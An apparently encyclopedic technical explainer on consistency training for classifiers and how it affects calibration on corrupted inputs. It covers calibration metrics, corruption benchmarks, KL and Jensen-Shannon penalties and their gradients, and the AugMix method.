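# Training for agreement between clean and corrupted inputs, and its effect on calibration

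## Calibration on corrupted inputs and the idea of training for agreement

A classifier sorts inputs into classes and gives each class a probability. Training for agreement, better known as consistency training, trains the model both to get the label right and to give nearly the same probabilities for an input and an altered copy of it. The alteration may be blur or noise in an image, or a typing error or rewording in a sentence. Researchers first used it to make models more accurate on poor inputs and to learn from unlabelled data, but it may not also make the probabilities trustworthy.

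A classifier might correctly label a clear photograph "dog" with 95% probability, then wrongly label a blurred copy "cat", also with 95% probability. The mistake is understandable because blur destroys information. The more serious problem is that the classifier's confidence did not fall. A hospital or factory that sends every answer below 90% to a human reviewer would accept this one without review.

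The clear photograph is the clean input, and the blurred one is its corrupted copy. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer, and calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when it falls short. Miscalibration can be detected only over many predictions. One wrong answer about a blurred dog doesn't show it, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets about 5 in 100 answers wrong at 95% confidence.

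### Measures of calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here is an invented test set of 100 predictions in three bins:

| Predictions in bin | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
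|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
| 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 50 | 96% | 38 | 76% | 20 points |

ECE = 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 14 points, or 0.14.

The first bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, but ECE ignores the direction of the gaps. The RMS calibration error squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more: √(0.2 × 5² + 0.3 × 10² + 0.5 × 20²) ≈ 15.3 points.

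Both numbers depend on the choice of bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 15 bins of equal width, while Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, put 100 predictions in each bin. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare. A more serious weakness is that a model can be perfectly calibrated but useless if it ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency of each class, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019).

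Two other scores close that loophole, because only the true probabilities get the best score on average. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. For the chosen answer alone, it equals the squared RMS calibration error plus the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy). If we treat every prediction in the three bins above as having its bin's mean confidence, the score is 0.0235 + 0.1997 ≈ 0.223. The second term makes up nearly nine tenths of the score and doesn't measure calibration, so a better Brier score doesn't always mean better calibration.

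Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The NLL is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for the clear dog and at least 3.0 for the blurred dog, whose true class gets a probability of at most 5%. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the total. NLL is also the standard training loss for classifiers, where it is called cross-entropy.

### Why accuracy and calibration come apart

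A model's calibration can change without its accuracy changing, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, while calibration depends on how high that probability is. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's raw class scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction without changing the ranking of the classes. Guo and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised NLL on held-out data. This reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer ResNet, a standard image network, on the 100-class image set CIFAR-100, without changing any of its answers.

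A network's accuracy can also improve while its predicted probabilities get worse. In one training run that Guo and colleagues tracked, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL was getting worse. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence.

Models can also be miscalibrated by being underconfident. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) trained ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, with Mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of images along with their labels. Accuracy improved but calibration got worse, because averaging and blended labels both lower confidence, and together they made the ensembles underconfident. Better accuracy on corrupted inputs is therefore not evidence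 of better calibration.

### The corruption benchmarks

To measure either property on corrupted inputs, most image researchers use test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption at five severities each, which makes 75 corrupted versions. The types fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for two sets of 32-by-32-pixel images, in 10 and 100 classes. The corruptions are meant not to change an image's correct label, so researchers can still score against the original labels.

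Networks should not train on the benchmarks' corruptions, though they may train on other distortions. Earlier work had found that a network fine-tuned on one kind of blur does not cope with other kinds, so testing a network on corruptions it has trained on gives little idea of how it would handle a new one. The benchmarks measure average performance on ordinary corruptions, not resistance to an adversary who searches for the worst possible alteration.

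Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied one spare corruption type per family as well, which is why some studies count more than 15.

### What corruption does to calibration

In the large early test, Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, applied 16 corruption types at five severities to the test sets, and compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. Calibration got worse with every method as the corruption got stronger. The figures below are ECE across the 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The upper quartile is the ECE that the worst quarter of those versions reach or exceed.

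| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helps but does not fully correct calibration on corrupted inputs, because it applies one temperature, fitted on clean validation data, to every input. When blur cuts accuracy in half, a temperature fitted on clean photographs corrects too little. On a third dataset, of clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising median ECE on shifted data from 9.7% to 11.3%.

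Hendrycks and colleagues also found that calibration worsened on corrupted images. Across four network designs with standard training, RMS calibration error averaged 5.7% on clean CIFAR-10 and 23.0% on CIFAR-10-C, a gap that agreement training would have to close.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) updates the 2019 picture by comparing older image networks with newer ones that had extensive pretraining. On ImageNet-C, the older networks became worse calibrated as severity rose, as expected. The newer ones started out underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as severity rose. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, which offsets part of the newer networks' initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence beforehand, and for EVA, one of the newer networks, it raised ECE by 3.4 points at the highest severity.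 After fine-tuning on a set of skin-lesion images, however, the newer networks were again worse calibrated under corruption. So a method that lowers confidence on corrupted inputs should help an overconfident network, but could easily hurt one that is already underconfident.

Synthetic corruption may also be a poor guide to the changes a deployed model encounters. Partly for that reason, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or geographic region. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Temperature scaling worked much better under shift when it was fitted on clean data plus a few unrelated photographs of textures, but this often worsened calibration on clean data.

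Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to calibration on corrupted inputs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite and aerial images, the rankings by accuracy and by ECE agreed moderately in most conditions (a rank correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6), but the correlation was about zero under the heaviest sensor noise.

### The agreement objective

Temperature scaling acts after training. Agreement training changes the loss itself. For a clean input x with label y and a corrupted copy x′, the general form is:

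loss = L(p(x), y) + λ · D(p(x), p(x′))

Here p(x) is the model's class probabilities for x, and L is the supervised loss, usually cross-entropy. D is the divergence penalty, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The penalty weight λ sets how much agreement matters relative to predicting the correct label. At each training step, the program makes a corrupted copy of the input, runs the model on both versions, adds the supervised loss to the weighted penalty, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum. The supervised loss is necessary because without it, a model could bring the penalty to zero by giving every image the same prediction. The choice of D also affects the model's confidence.

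Plain data augmentation uses the same corrupted copies differently. It gives each copy the label of the original and treats it as one more training example:

loss = L(p(x), y) + L(p(x′), y)

Augmentation alone has no term that rewards agreement between the clean and corrupted predictions. Suppose the model gives a clean photograph 60% dog and 40% wolf, and the label is "dog". Augmentation pushes the prediction for the blurred copy towards 100% dog, however bad the blur. The divergence penalty pushes the two predictions towards each other, and it is zero if both are 60% dog and 40% wolf. It needs no label, so it can also be used on unlabelled data. A method can use both losses at once, but it is then harder to tell which one produced the result.

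Neither loss includes a term for calibration. If training brings the two predictions together and the answers on blurred copies become as accurate as those on clean inputs, the model is equally well calibrated on both. If confidence matches but accuracy stays lower on the blurred copies, the model is overconfident on them. The formula alone does not determine which will happen.

### Early versions, 2014 and 2016

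The idea of training for agreement predates the benchmarks. In *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014) started with noise inside the model. Their main example was dropout, which switches off random units during training, so that one parent network produces many slightly different child networks. They called this collection a pseudo-ensemble and added a penalty for disagreement within it. Noise on the input is a special case, because it is equivalent to adding a first layer that copies the input and then perturbing that layer.

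In their most telling experiment, on MNIST handwritten digits, Bachman and colleagues applied the label loss only to the undisturbed parent network. The disturbed child networks affected training only through the agreement penalty, a KL divergence between output probabilities. Test error was 1.08%, nearly as low as the 1.05% for ordinary dropout, which trains the disturbed networks directly on the labels. Because the penalty needs no labels, they could also apply it to unlabelled digits.

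Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, applied the objective above, almost unchanged, to large image networks. They were worried about instability, such as a classifier's score for "fox" jumping from 27% to 63% between two neighbouring video frames that looked identical to a person. They made corrupted copies by adding random noise to every pixel of the clean images, and applied the supervised loss only to the clean images.

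Zheng and colleagues left it out for a practical reason. When they used the noisy images as plain augmentation on an image-ranking task, the network underfit, and the ranking score dropped from 7,312 to 6,300, and to 5,065 with stronger noise. With stability training the score was 7,368. On ImageNet, accuracy on clean images barely changed (77.8% before, 77.9% after), while accuracy on heavily compressed JPEG images rose from 61.1% to 67.9%. The training noise looked nothing like JPEG damage, so the gain carried over to a corruption the network had not been trained on. They reported precision and ranking scores but did not measure calibration.

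An underfitting result on one ranking task is weak evidence for preferring agreement to augmentation in general. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared the two more broadly on ImageNet images. Stability training matched or beat augmentation for specific transformations. It also gave more consistent robustness to distortion types and strengths absent from training, and depended less on the choice of settings. These results are decent evidence for preferring agreement when the goal is robustness. The test for calibration came the same year with AugMix, an image method that builds on both early papers.

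## What the divergence penalty does to confidence

The agreement objective does not specify the divergence D. The usual choices differ in how they penalize a mismatch between a confident prediction and an unsure one, so the choice affects how far training moves each prediction and whether confidence rises or falls.

### KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of class probabilities p and q is

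KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with each class weighted by p. Swapping p and q changes the weights, so the order matters. Suppose a two-class model gives (0.9, 0.1) for a clean photograph and (0.6, 0.4) for its blurred copy:

KL(clean‖corrupted) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

KL(corrupted‖clean) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311

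The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Symmetrised KL adds the divergences in both directions, which gives 0.538 here, though some methods halve the sum.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each prediction with their mean m, here (0.75, 0.25), and averages the two KL divergences: ½ × 0.072 + ½ × 0.054 ≈ 0.063. It also has a form in terms of entropy, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero for a certain prediction and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for an even split between two classes. Multiplying out the logarithms gives

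JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)] = 0.562 − ½(0.325 + 0.673) ≈ 0.063

So JS measures how much uncertainty is added by averaging the two predictions. It is zero for two identical 50–50 predictions and reaches its maximum for a pair, ln 2, when the predictions are certain of opposite classes. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (2019) proves this bound from the fact that each probability is at most twice the matching probability in the mean.

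KL has no such ceiling. If the prediction on the blurred copy stays at (0.5, 0.5) while confidence on the clean photograph rises from 99% to 99.99%, KL(corrupted‖clean) rises from 1.61 to 3.91, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. In this example, KL(clean‖corrupted) levels off at 0.69 and JS at 0.22.

JS is also about a quarter the size of KL when two predictions are close, so a penalty weight of 12 on JS has roughly the same effect as a weight of 3 on KL. Penalty weights are therefore not comparable between methods that use different divergences.

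### Gradients

Training follows the gradient of the penalty, that is, how fast it changes as the model's raw class scores (logits) change. For a corrupted prediction q and a clean prediction p that stays constant, the derivatives with respect to the logit of class k are:

- KL(p‖q): qₖ − pₖ
- KL(q‖p): qₖ[ln(qₖ/pₖ) − KL(q‖p)]
- JS(p, q): ½qₖ[ln(qₖ/mₖ) − KL(q‖m)]

The table applies these formulas, and the matching ones for the clean side, to the pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). Each pull is the absolute value of the derivative for the first class.

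| Penalty | Value | Pull raising the corrupted prediction | Pull lowering the clean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(clean‖corrupted) | 0.226 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| KL(corrupted‖clean) | 0.311 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Symmetrised KL (sum) | 0.538 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| JS | 0.063 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

In every row the penalty also lowers confidence on the clean photograph, even if the model has labelled it correctly.

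The differences are much larger for a confident mistake. Suppose the clean prediction is still (0.9, 0.1) but the blurred copy gets (0.01, 0.99), like the blurred dog that the classifier called a cat. The pull on the corrupted prediction is 0.89 with KL(clean‖corrupted), 0.07 with KL(corrupted‖clean) and 0.02 with JS. The last two are small because they contain the factor qₖ, which is nearly zero here. KL(clean‖corrupted) is the best of the three at correcting confident mistakes on corrupted copies, provided the clean prediction is right.

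Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Knowledge Distillation via Dropout*, compared these gradients in a real network. They penalised symmetrised KL between two dropout predictions for the same image, and separated the gradient through KL's first argument from the gradient through its second. The two pointed in increasingly different directions as training went on. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74.8% without the penalty, 76.3% and 76.6% with either gradient alone, and 77.0% with both. ECE on clean images fell from 12.0% to 7.5% with the full penalty. However, these experiments compared dropout passes, not clean and corrupted inputs.

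### Holding the clean prediction fixed

A stop-gradient tells the training program to treat one prediction as a constant. If the clean prediction is the constant, the penalty no longer pulls it down, and only the corrupted prediction moves towards it. The KL penalty then simplifies:

KL(p‖q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ − H(p)

The last term is now constant, so minimising the penalty is the same as training on the corrupted copy with cross-entropy, using the clean prediction as a soft label. UDA, covered in a later section, works this way.

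*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) analyses the tradeoff in using soft labels to train a language model's extra output layers, which predict words further ahead. The model's ordinary next-word predictions act as the teacher and supply the soft labels. A one-hot label instead gives 100% to the word that occurred, which is a random draw from the words that could have followed, so the label is right on average but makes the gradient noisy. Soft labels remove this noise but introduce a bias equal to the teacher's error, because the penalty does not compare the teacher with the data. In agreement training, the teacher is the model's prediction on the clean input. If it is overconfident, the penalty trains the model to be overconfident on the corrupted input as well.

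A stop-gradient on the clean prediction blocks only the penalty's gradient through that prediction. The same parameters produce both predictions, so an update that changes the corrupted prediction can still change the clean one.

### When agreement carries calibration over

If a corruption is label-preserving, it leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model that gives identical probabilities to every test input and its label-preserving corrupted copy is exactly as well calibrated on the corrupted inputs as on the clean ones.

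Each clean test input x gives a pair (p(x), y), the prediction and the correct label. Its corrupted copy x′ gives (p(x′), y), with the same y because the corruption preserves the label. Since p(x′) = p(x), the two pairs are identical, so the clean and corrupted test sets have the same list of pairs. ECE, RMS calibration error, the Brier score, NLL and accuracy depend only on that list, so each has the same value on both sets.

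With perfect agreement, a model has the same calibration error on clean and corrupted inputs, but that error can be large. A model with 95% mean confidence and 85% accuracy on clean inputs is 10 points overconfident there, and it will be 10 points overconfident on the corrupted copies too. Perfect agreement would close the gap that Hendrycks and colleagues found between calibration on clean and corrupted images, but the size of the shared error would depend on how the rest of training affected the clean predictions.

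The conditions also apply to the test inputs, but the penalty acts only on training inputs and the alterations used in training. A network's predictions for clean and altered versions of its training images can match almost perfectly, yet still differ on new images or under a new type of blur.

Exact agreement is sufficient for this transfer but not necessary. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a weaker condition, which applies to all the inputs that a model gives the same probabilities, such as 80% dog and 20% wolf. The model's calibration at that prediction carries over from one set of inputs to another if and only if the average true probability of each class among those inputs is the same in both sets. Individual inputs need not match, and the sets can contain different proportions of confident predictions. The theorem assumes that any particular input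 has the same label probabilities in both sets.

A well-calibrated model may need to be less confident on a corrupted input than on the clean original. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on both clean photographs and blurred copies, with confidence and accuracy both at 95% on the photographs and 70% on the copies. In a two-class task, KL(clean‖corrupted) is then 0.20, and training would push the two predictions together, because the divergence penalty can't distinguish a justified loss of confidence from a harmful one. If the blur has removed information and accuracy on the copies cannot rise, closing the gap makes calibration worse on at least one of the two sets.

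### Approximate agreement

Trained networks never agree exactly, so it helps to know how large a confidence gap a small divergence allows. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and the confidence gap cannot exceed it. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

Even a KL of 0.02 allows a gap of √0.01 = 0.1. The bound is nearly exact here, since (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) differ by 0.1 and the KL between them is 0.0201. *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that the constant cannot be improved. For JS the matching bound is √(2·JS), so a JS of 0.005 allows the same gap.

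The inequality also holds for averages over a test set. A mean KL of 0.02 limits the mean confidence gap to 0.1, but the gap can be larger on some inputs. If the KL is zero on nine tenths of the inputs and 0.2 on the rest, the mean is still 0.02, but the gap on the remaining tenth can be as large as 0.32.

The predicted class can also change even when the divergence is small. The predictions (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) have the same confidence and a KL divergence of only 0.02, but their top classes differ. With a total variation of 0.1, an answer can change only if it leads the runner-up by 20 points or less, so confident answers stay the same. Accuracy can still fall if many inputs have leads this narrow.

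Teoh prefers KL to a penalty on total variation, even though Teoh's application depends on total variation, because KL is smooth and its gradient doesn't vanish when the trained prediction gives too little probability to an outcome. KL(clean‖corrupted) had the same gradient advantage with the confidently wrong copy.

### When the alteration changes the label

The transfer argument fails if the corruption does not preserve the label. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, and dropping "not" from a film review can reverse its meaning. The penalty applies equally to copies whose labels have changed.

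Consider a two-class task in which the model is right on 95% of clean inputs, at 95% confidence, and the alteration flips the correct label of 20% of them, regardless of whether the model was right. If the model agrees perfectly with itself, its accuracy on the copies is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

A model that was perfectly calibrated on clean inputs is now 18 points overconfident on the corrupted copies, because its confidence is still 95%. Its divergence penalty is zero. If nothing in the copies shows which labels have flipped, the calibrated confidence is 77%, but lowering the model's confidence on the copies to that level would raise KL(clean‖corrupted) from zero to 0.12.

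Adding label loss on the copies, as in plain augmentation, does not solve this unless someone relabels them.

### When the corruption destroys information

Heavy blur can make an image impossible to recognise without changing its correct label. In that case, a divergence penalty without a stop-gradient can make the model underconfident on clean inputs.

Take a two-class task and a copy so damaged that the model can do no better than (0.5, 0.5). Hold that prediction there and let q be the probability of the correct class on the clean input. With cross-entropy and KL(corrupted‖clean), the loss is

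−ln q + λ[−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q) − ln 2]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 + λ/2)/q = (λ/2)/(1 − q), so q = (1 + λ/2)/(1 + λ)

Without the penalty, the best q is 1. It falls to 0.75 at λ = 1 and 0.54 at λ = 12. With the larger penalty, the model still chooses the right class for a perfectly legible clean input, but its confidence is barely above chance. If all clean inputs were like this, accuracy would be 100% and ECE would be 46 points.

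The other divergences have no such simple formula, but solving for the minimum numerically gives the following values of q:

| Penalty weight | KL(corrupted‖clean) | KL(clean‖corrupted) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

JS is gentler at the same weight, but its smaller scale usually leads researchers to choose a larger one.

The formula for KL(corrupted‖clean) is the same as for label smoothing, a standard technique that trains on a blend of the one-hot label and equal probabilities for all classes. If the equal probabilities make up a share ε of the blend, the two match when ε = λ/(1 + λ). A common setting, ε = 0.1, corresponds to λ = 0.11, while λ = 1 gives ε = 0.5 and λ = 12 gives ε = 0.92. *Deep Interpretable Classification and Weakly-Supervised Segmentation of Histology Images via Max-Min Uncertainty* (2020) derives the underlying identity,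 which is that KL from equal probabilities to a prediction equals, up to a constant, cross-entropy with equal probabilities as the label. KL in the opposite direction equals minus the prediction's entropy, up to a constant, so minimizing it directly increases uncertainty.

The effect is milder in practice for two reasons. First, most copies remain legible. If only one copy in ten is ruined and the rest agree with the clean prediction, the effective penalty weight is a tenth of λ, and the best q rises to 0.95 at λ = 1 and 0.73 at λ = 12. Second, unlike label smoothing, the penalty lowers confidence mainly on inputs whose copies are hard for the model.

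That selectivity can be useful when the clean input is ambiguous. In medical image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, experts often disagree about where a boundary is. *Boundary-weighted logit consistency improves calibration of segmentation networks* (2023) reports that a penalty for disagreement between transformed copies prevents overconfidence at such pixels. Smoothing there reflects real doubt about the label, whereas in the example above the doubt comes only from the damaged copy.

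A stop-gradient on the clean prediction avoids the problem in this idealised case, because only the label loss then determines that prediction. Suppose ruined copies of dogs and wolves look identical, and there are equally many of each. The penalty would train the model's prediction on the ruined copies to match the average of the clean predictions, (0.5, 0.5), which is calibrated because each copy is equally likely to be a dog or a wolf.

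Real networks show the predicted underconfidence. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) compares several training methods on clean CIFAR-10. It also measures overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Method | Agreement penalty | ECE | Overconfidence error |
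|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial training | None | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| TRADES | With the worst small alteration | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| AugMax | With deliberately hard augmentations | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| AugMix | With random augmentations | 1.0% | 0.0% |

TRADES and AugMax have zero overconfidence error, so their calibration error must be underconfidence. Adversarial training is the most informative comparison for TRADES, because both methods search for small pixel changes that mislead the network. Adversarial training applies the label loss to the altered images, while TRADES applies it to the clean ones and adds a KL penalty for disagreement between the predictions on the two. Because the methods also differ in where they apply the label loss, the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, but the result is what one would expect from the argument. AugMix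 and AugMax used the same penalty weight, 12, which suggests that the difficulty of the altered copies matters a good deal.

*Consistency Calibration* (2024) also offers evidence about strength, though it does not change training. It estimates confidence from how consistently a trained classifier labels altered copies of an image. Weak alterations reduced calibration error considerably, but stronger ones worsened both calibration and accuracy. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) handles strong alterations by dropping the requirement of equal confidence. It trains on augmented images with softened labels, which give the correct class a probability below 1.

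### Small noise and the Fisher information

Ruined copies are one extreme. At the other, where the corruption is a tiny amount of random noise, it is possible to work out what the penalty rewards. Let x′ = x + δ, where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Expanding ln pₖ(x + δ) to second order in δ gives

KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀG(x)δ, where G(x) = Σₖ pₖ (∇ln pₖ)(∇ln pₖ)ᵀ

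The gradients are with respect to the input. The first-order term disappears because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes cancel. G is the input Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to small changes in the input. Averaging over the noise leaves only its diagonal:

expected KL ≈ (σ²/2) · trace G(x) = (σ²/2) · Σₖ pₖ‖∇ln pₖ‖²

If training draws σ uniformly between zero and a maximum, as Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis do, the factor becomes σ²ₘₐₓ/6. A later section covers their experiments with this noise.

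With two classes, the trace is p(1 − p)‖∇s‖², where s is the difference between the two logits. The network can therefore lower the penalty either by making s less sensitive to the input, which is the intended effect, or by moving p towards 0 or 1, where p(1 − p) is small. At equal sensitivity, the penalty at 99% confidence is about 1/24 of the penalty at 60%.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 raises confidence, which lowers the penalty, but also raises sensitivity, which increases it. For small noise, the penalty is then proportional to s²p(1 − p), which peaks at s ≈ 2.4, or about 92% confidence. Below that point, shrinking the logits lowers the penalty and makes the model less confident. Above it, enlarging them lowers the penalty, so training can make an already confident model more confident.

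Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis go on to equate the Fisher information with the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, and conclude that the penalty flattens the loss around each training image. The full curvature, however, has two terms:

∇²L = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²fₖ

Here fₖ is the logit of class k, J contains the logits' first derivatives with respect to the input, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is G. Their proof leaves out the second, which contains the curvature of the logits. In general the equality holds only where the logits are locally linear in the input. They are linear inside each region of a network built entirely from piecewise linear units, but not across the boundaries between regions or in networks with smooth units. The second term is also small when the prediction is close to the label. The Fisher result doesn't require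 local linearity, but it does require noise small enough for the expansion to hold, and most of the benchmark corruptions are far from small.

### The generalised Jensen-Shannon loss

So far the label loss and the divergence penalty have been separate terms in a weighted sum. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, combine them in one divergence. They treat the one-hot label as a probability distribution and compute the JS divergence among the label and the predictions for two or more altered copies of the input. The label has weight π, and the predictions share the remaining 1 − π equally.

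For two predictions p₁ and p₂ with mean p̄, this splits exactly into two parts:

JS(label, p₁, p₂) = JS_π(label, p̄) + (1 − π) · JS(p₁, p₂)

The first part fits the mean prediction to the label, and the second penalizes disagreement between the predictions. With the label (1, 0), π = ½ and the two earlier predictions, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the label-fitting part is 0.096 and the agreement part is ½ × 0.063 = 0.032, for a total of 0.127. π sets the balance between them, so there is no separate λ.

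The loss was designed for training sets with some wrong labels. As networks trained with cross-entropy memorised those labels, their predictions for altered copies of an image agreed less, and agreement fell most for mislabelled images. *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2021) tests the agreement term separately on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels corrupted. Accuracy was 71.0% with a JS loss on a single prediction, 68.7% with only the label-fitting term on the mean of two predictions, and 74.3% with the agreement term added. Averaging two predictions did not help by itself, so the gain came from the agreement term.

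That ablation measured accuracy, but there is reason to expect worse calibration. When π is close to zero, the label-fitting part, suitably rescaled, behaves like cross-entropy. When π is close to 1, it behaves like half the absolute difference between label and prediction, which is much more robust to wrong labels. These losses favour different levels of confidence. Suppose 70% of a group of images are labelled "dog" and 30% "wolf", and the network cannot tell them apart. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts 70% dog, and the average absolute difference is lowest at 100%. At π = ½, the generalised JS loss is lowest at about 82%. This holds whether or not the two copies are different, because the agreement term is zero when both predictions are 82%.

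The extra confidence moves the prediction closer to the truth if the 30% are labelling errors, but it is overconfidence if the images are ambiguous. AugMix avoids this trade-off by using cross-entropy for the label and JS only for agreement.

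## AugMix: mixed augmentations and a Jensen-Shannon penalty

Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix to make image classifiers more accurate and better calibrated on corruptions they had not trained on. It makes varied corrupted copies of each training image and applies a Jensen-Shannon penalty when the network's predictions on those copies and on the clean image disagree. Either the copies or the penalty could change a network's calibration, so the interpretation of an experiment depends on which of them it varies.

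### Making the corrupted copies

AugMix uses nine simple operations. Five are geometric: rotation, and shearing and translation along each axis. The other four change pixel values. Posterise reduces the number of colour levels, solarise inverts the brightest pixels, and equalise and autocontrast spread out the range of brightness. After the usual random crop and flip, the program makes a corrupted copy in four steps:

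1. It picks three operations at random and applies the first, the first two or all three in sequence, with equal probability. Operations that come in different strengths, such as rotation, get a random one.
2. It does this three times, starting from the clean image each time, which gives three differently altered images.
3. It draws three random weights that sum to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, and uses them to average the three images pixel by pixel.
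4. It draws a number b between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, and blends b parts of the clean image with 1 − b parts of the average.

With the default settings, every combination of weights is equally likely, and so is every value of b. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and b is 0.4, the mixed image is 40% the clean image and 30%, 18% and 12% the three altered ones. The program then repeats the whole procedure to make a second copy.

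A long chain of operations produces variety but soon makes the image unrecognizable. AugMix instead averages several short chains, which preserves variety, then blends the result with the original to keep the copy close to it. In one copy in ten, the clean image makes up at least 90% of the blend. These mild changes probably help calibration as well as accuracy, since badly damaged copies can make a network underconfident.

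The augmented copies preserve the label only approximately. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a carelessly chosen operation can change the correct label, such as a colour change that turns one kind of bird into another. Within their own set of operations, error on ImageNet-C hardly changed when they varied the number or length of the chains, or the shape of the random distributions.

### The loss

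For a clean image with prediction p and label y, and two corrupted copies with predictions p₁ and p₂, the training loss is

loss = cross-entropy(p, y) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂)

The three-way JS divergence works like the two-way version. With M as the mean of the three predictions,

JS(p, p₁, p₂) = ⅓[KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

The penalty weight λ is 12 in the original implementation. Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues kept that value in *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), where they applied the same loss to other augmentations.

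Suppose a two-class network assigns the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean image, 80% on the first augmented copy and 40% on the second. The mean is 70%, and the KL divergences of the three predictions from it are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192. Their average, 0.111, is the JS divergence. With a weight of 12, the JS penalty adds 1.34 to the loss, while the cross-entropy on the clean image adds 0.11, so a single misclassified copy can raise the loss far more than the cross-entropy term does.

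AugMix computes the supervised loss only on the clean image, as in the stability training of Zheng and colleagues. The label therefore influences the predictions on the augmented copies only through agreement with the clean prediction. The loss has no stop-gradient, so the penalty also pulls the clean prediction towards the predictions on the copies.

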